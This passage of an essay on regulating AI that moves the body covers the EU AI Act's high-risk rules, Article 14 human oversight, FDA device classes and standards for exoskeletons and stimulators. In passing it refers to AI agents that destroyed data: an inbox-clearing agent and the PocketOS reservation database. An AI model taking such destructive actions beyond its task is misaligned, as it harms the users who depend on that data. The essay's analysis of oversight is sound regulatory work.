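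"Safety components" include AI meant to prevent harm, such as a camera system that stops a robot when somebody walks up to it, and AI whose failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. The Commission's examples include lane assistance that a company offers for comfort but that could steer a car into a collision. By the same logic, a company couldn't avoid the rule by describing its arm-moving software as a convenience.

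The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience.

The rule can also apply to AI sold separately from the device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that consumer products, add-ons, software updates and remote services can all be high-risk. A cloud model that steers a certified exoskeleton could therefore be high-risk itself. This consultation draft predates the amendment, so the final wording may differ.

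| Device | Main EU product law | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation exoskeleton with a learned controller | Medical devices | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment |
| Automated insulin controller | Medical devices | Probably, if the algorithm counts as AI |
| Warehouse exoskeleton | Machinery | Only if it needs an outside assessment, and then through machinery law |
| Muscle stimulator for fitness | General product, electrical and radio rules | Probably not |
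| Agent that sorts email | None of these | No |

The insulin entry is uncertain because many pumps use software that only follows rules written by people, and the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Even if two pumps posed the same danger to a sleeping wearer, only the one with a learned algorithm would have to meet Article 14.

### The dates, and how to stay outside them

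The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

| Law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 |
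| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Most devices that move the body fall under the last date, but the rules won't cover models already on sale by then unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, lawfully selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt a model. A company that sells its first AI exoskeleton in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption avoids recertifying thousands of existing products, but it also gives companies a reason to rush a design to market and then leave it unchanged.

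Until then, older product laws set most of the requirements. Under the Medical Device Regulation, devices above the lowest risk class generally need an outside assessment. Treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines what they do, such as closed-loop systems, belong in the highest class.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It requires that machines with self-evolving control software stay within their defined task and space, and that people can correct them at all times. The amendment also moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, so the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act, although the Commission can lift requirements that medical law already covers equally well. Different laws will therefore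 govern the stop button on a warehouse worker's exoskeleton and on a similar one worn by a stroke patient. Whether the two people are equally protected will depend on requirements the Commission has yet to adopt.

The amended Act also requires the company that supplies a device maker's AI model to set out, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. A supplier of a general-purpose model can't avoid this by releasing the model as open source. If somebody else turns a company's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the company must help the new provider unless it has clearly ruled out that use. Companies may well include such an exclusion in their terms routinely.

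### The United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company can usually sell a class II device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets any special requirements for its type. A class III device normally needs approval based on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

In the United States, powered muscle stimulators and powered exoskeletons for people with weak or paralysed legs are class II devices. The first hybrid closed-loop insulin system went through class III approval in 2016, but automated insulin controllers designed to work with other companies' pumps and sensors have been class II since 2019. European law puts closed-loop insulin systems in its highest-risk class. The American route makes it easier to combine parts from different makers, but it also means more companies share responsibility when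 a combination fails.

A stimulator whose movements come from a general-purpose language model has no obvious earlier device to compare it with, so the FDA would probably treat it as a new type of device and set requirements for it first.

The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices, finalised in September 2023, recommends that companies analyse how the sensor, algorithm, actuator and patient affect one another, plan for the device's fallback mode, and consider whether operators will become complacent or lose track of what the device is doing. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to persuade the FDA some other way.

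An FDA guidance first finalised in December 2024 lets a company describe in advance how it will change an AI model and test each change. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that controls its own model, but it is hard to see how one could promise the same for a commercial cloud model that its supplier alters without notice. In January 2025 the FDA also published a draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life.

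### What the standards add

Laws tend to state aims, and technical standards describe how to meet them. Four are particularly relevant here.

| Standard | Edition | Covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | 2007, amended 2013 and 2020 | Medical closed-loop controllers | A development process for the whole loop, including what happens when it fails |
| IEC 60601-2-10 | 2012, amended 2016 and 2023 | Medical nerve and muscle stimulators | Limits on electrical output, and warnings |
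| ISO 13482 | 2014 | Personal-care robots, including wearable ones that aren't medical | Risk assessment and protective stops for robots in contact with people |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | 2019 | Medical robots for rehabilitation and for assisting movement | Safety of the parts that move the patient, and the operator's awareness of the situation |

ISO has been revising its personal-care standard to cover service robots more widely, so a designer needs to check which edition applies.

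The stimulator standard limits the output to 50 milliamps at the low pulse frequencies used to contract muscles. This is a root-mean-square value, a kind of average that includes the pauses between pulses, so individual pulses can be much stronger. The limit protects against burns and dangerous currents through the body, but not against movements that the wearer can't resist. The finger press in Tanaka and colleagues' experiment took pulses of only 10.8 milliamps on average.

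None of the four was written for a language model that invents a new movement for each request. Testing a stimulator's fixed programmes is manageable, but a model can produce more sequences than anyone could test, so the evidence has to come from the limits placed on the model. Mueller and colleagues also note that the field has no standard way of reporting what a body-moving system can and can't do, so a clinician can't easily compare two suits when choosing one for a patient.

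### What falls outside

**Hobby builds.** Human Operator was an unsold weekend prototype. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, the AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The builders' exemption would weaken if they gave out kits, because someone who supplies a system free of charge can count as a provider. Regulating what people do to their own arms at home would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce. But the exemption does not protect bystanders, and according to the European Commission's *Recital 13*, a system can affect people other than its user. An injured visitor would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

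**Wellness products.** A stimulator sold in Europe for fitness or learning the piano, with no medical purpose, generally isn't a medical device. General product-safety law still applies, and a wireless stimulator must also meet radio rules. Under the amended AI Act, a product isn't high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only for radio interference. In the United States, the legal definition of a device includes products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, and the FDA already regulates muscle stimulators sold for toning. A stimulator for learning the piano could therefore be a medical device in the United States even if it's an ordinary consumer product in Europe.

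**Computer agents.** Software that clears an inbox isn't a regulated product of this kind, so Article 14 wouldn't have helped Summer Yue. An agent is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. The amendment creates a category for "agentic AI" only to describe what outside assessors are qualified to check.

The new liability directive covers destroyed data only if people don't use it for professional purposes. It could apply to 15 years of family photos but not to the PocketOS reservation database, so Crane's customers would have had to rely on their contracts.

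**Abandoned devices.** EU law now requires medical device manufacturers to give notice, normally six months ahead, if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could cause serious harm. Notice would have helped Argus II users, but it would not have fixed a broken processing unit. The essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* proposes that makers of the highest-risk neural devices deposit their source code, model weights and compiler keys in a public trust before the FDA approves the product. If the company went bankrupt or ended support, the code would become public. Basic functions such as walking and grasping would also have to work without the company's servers.

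The second requirement seems more useful, because it keeps a device working from the first day without support. Public code lets volunteers fix software, but it doesn't provide new electrodes, and it raises the kettle problem again. If a volunteer's update makes an arm hit a bystander, the EU directive may not apply, because it exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, and the original company may no longer exist. The trust would need money for testing and compensation as well as a copy of the code.

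### A duty to oversee with no time to act

Article 14 depends on somebody being able to step in. In the kettle case, the arm swings for half a second. Using the invented times from the hot-pan example, the wearer would need 1.1 seconds to stop it by pulling back and 2.1 seconds by voice, so even an excellent stop button would not prevent the colleague from being scalded.

If regulators accept the button as sufficient, the duty could make matters worse. The manufacturer could cite the button as proof of oversight, and the wearer would look negligent for not pressing it, even though nobody could have pressed it in time.

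A stricter reading of Article 14 is more useful. The article requires oversight to be effective, suited to the system's autonomy, and aimed at preventing or minimising risk. The provider should therefore have to show, for each dangerous movement, that the stopping time is shorter than the time to harm. If it isn't, the button can't count as protection against that movement, and the provider has to slow the arm, weaken the current or move the decision earlier. Article 14 supports an earlier decision because it includes the choice not to use the system in a particular situation. It is unknown whether authorities will adopt this stricter reading, because the rule doesn't yet apply to these devices.

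The same test would give a fairer account of the wearer's responsibility. Ho and colleagues' suit took about 24 seconds to plan a movement and then asked for confirmation, which is long enough to put down a kettle. If the suit had announced "I will move your left arm" and the wearer had agreed with the kettle still in that hand, she would share the blame. But the suit announced only "I will move fingers and arm", and someone reaching for a window on her right would assume the right arm would move.
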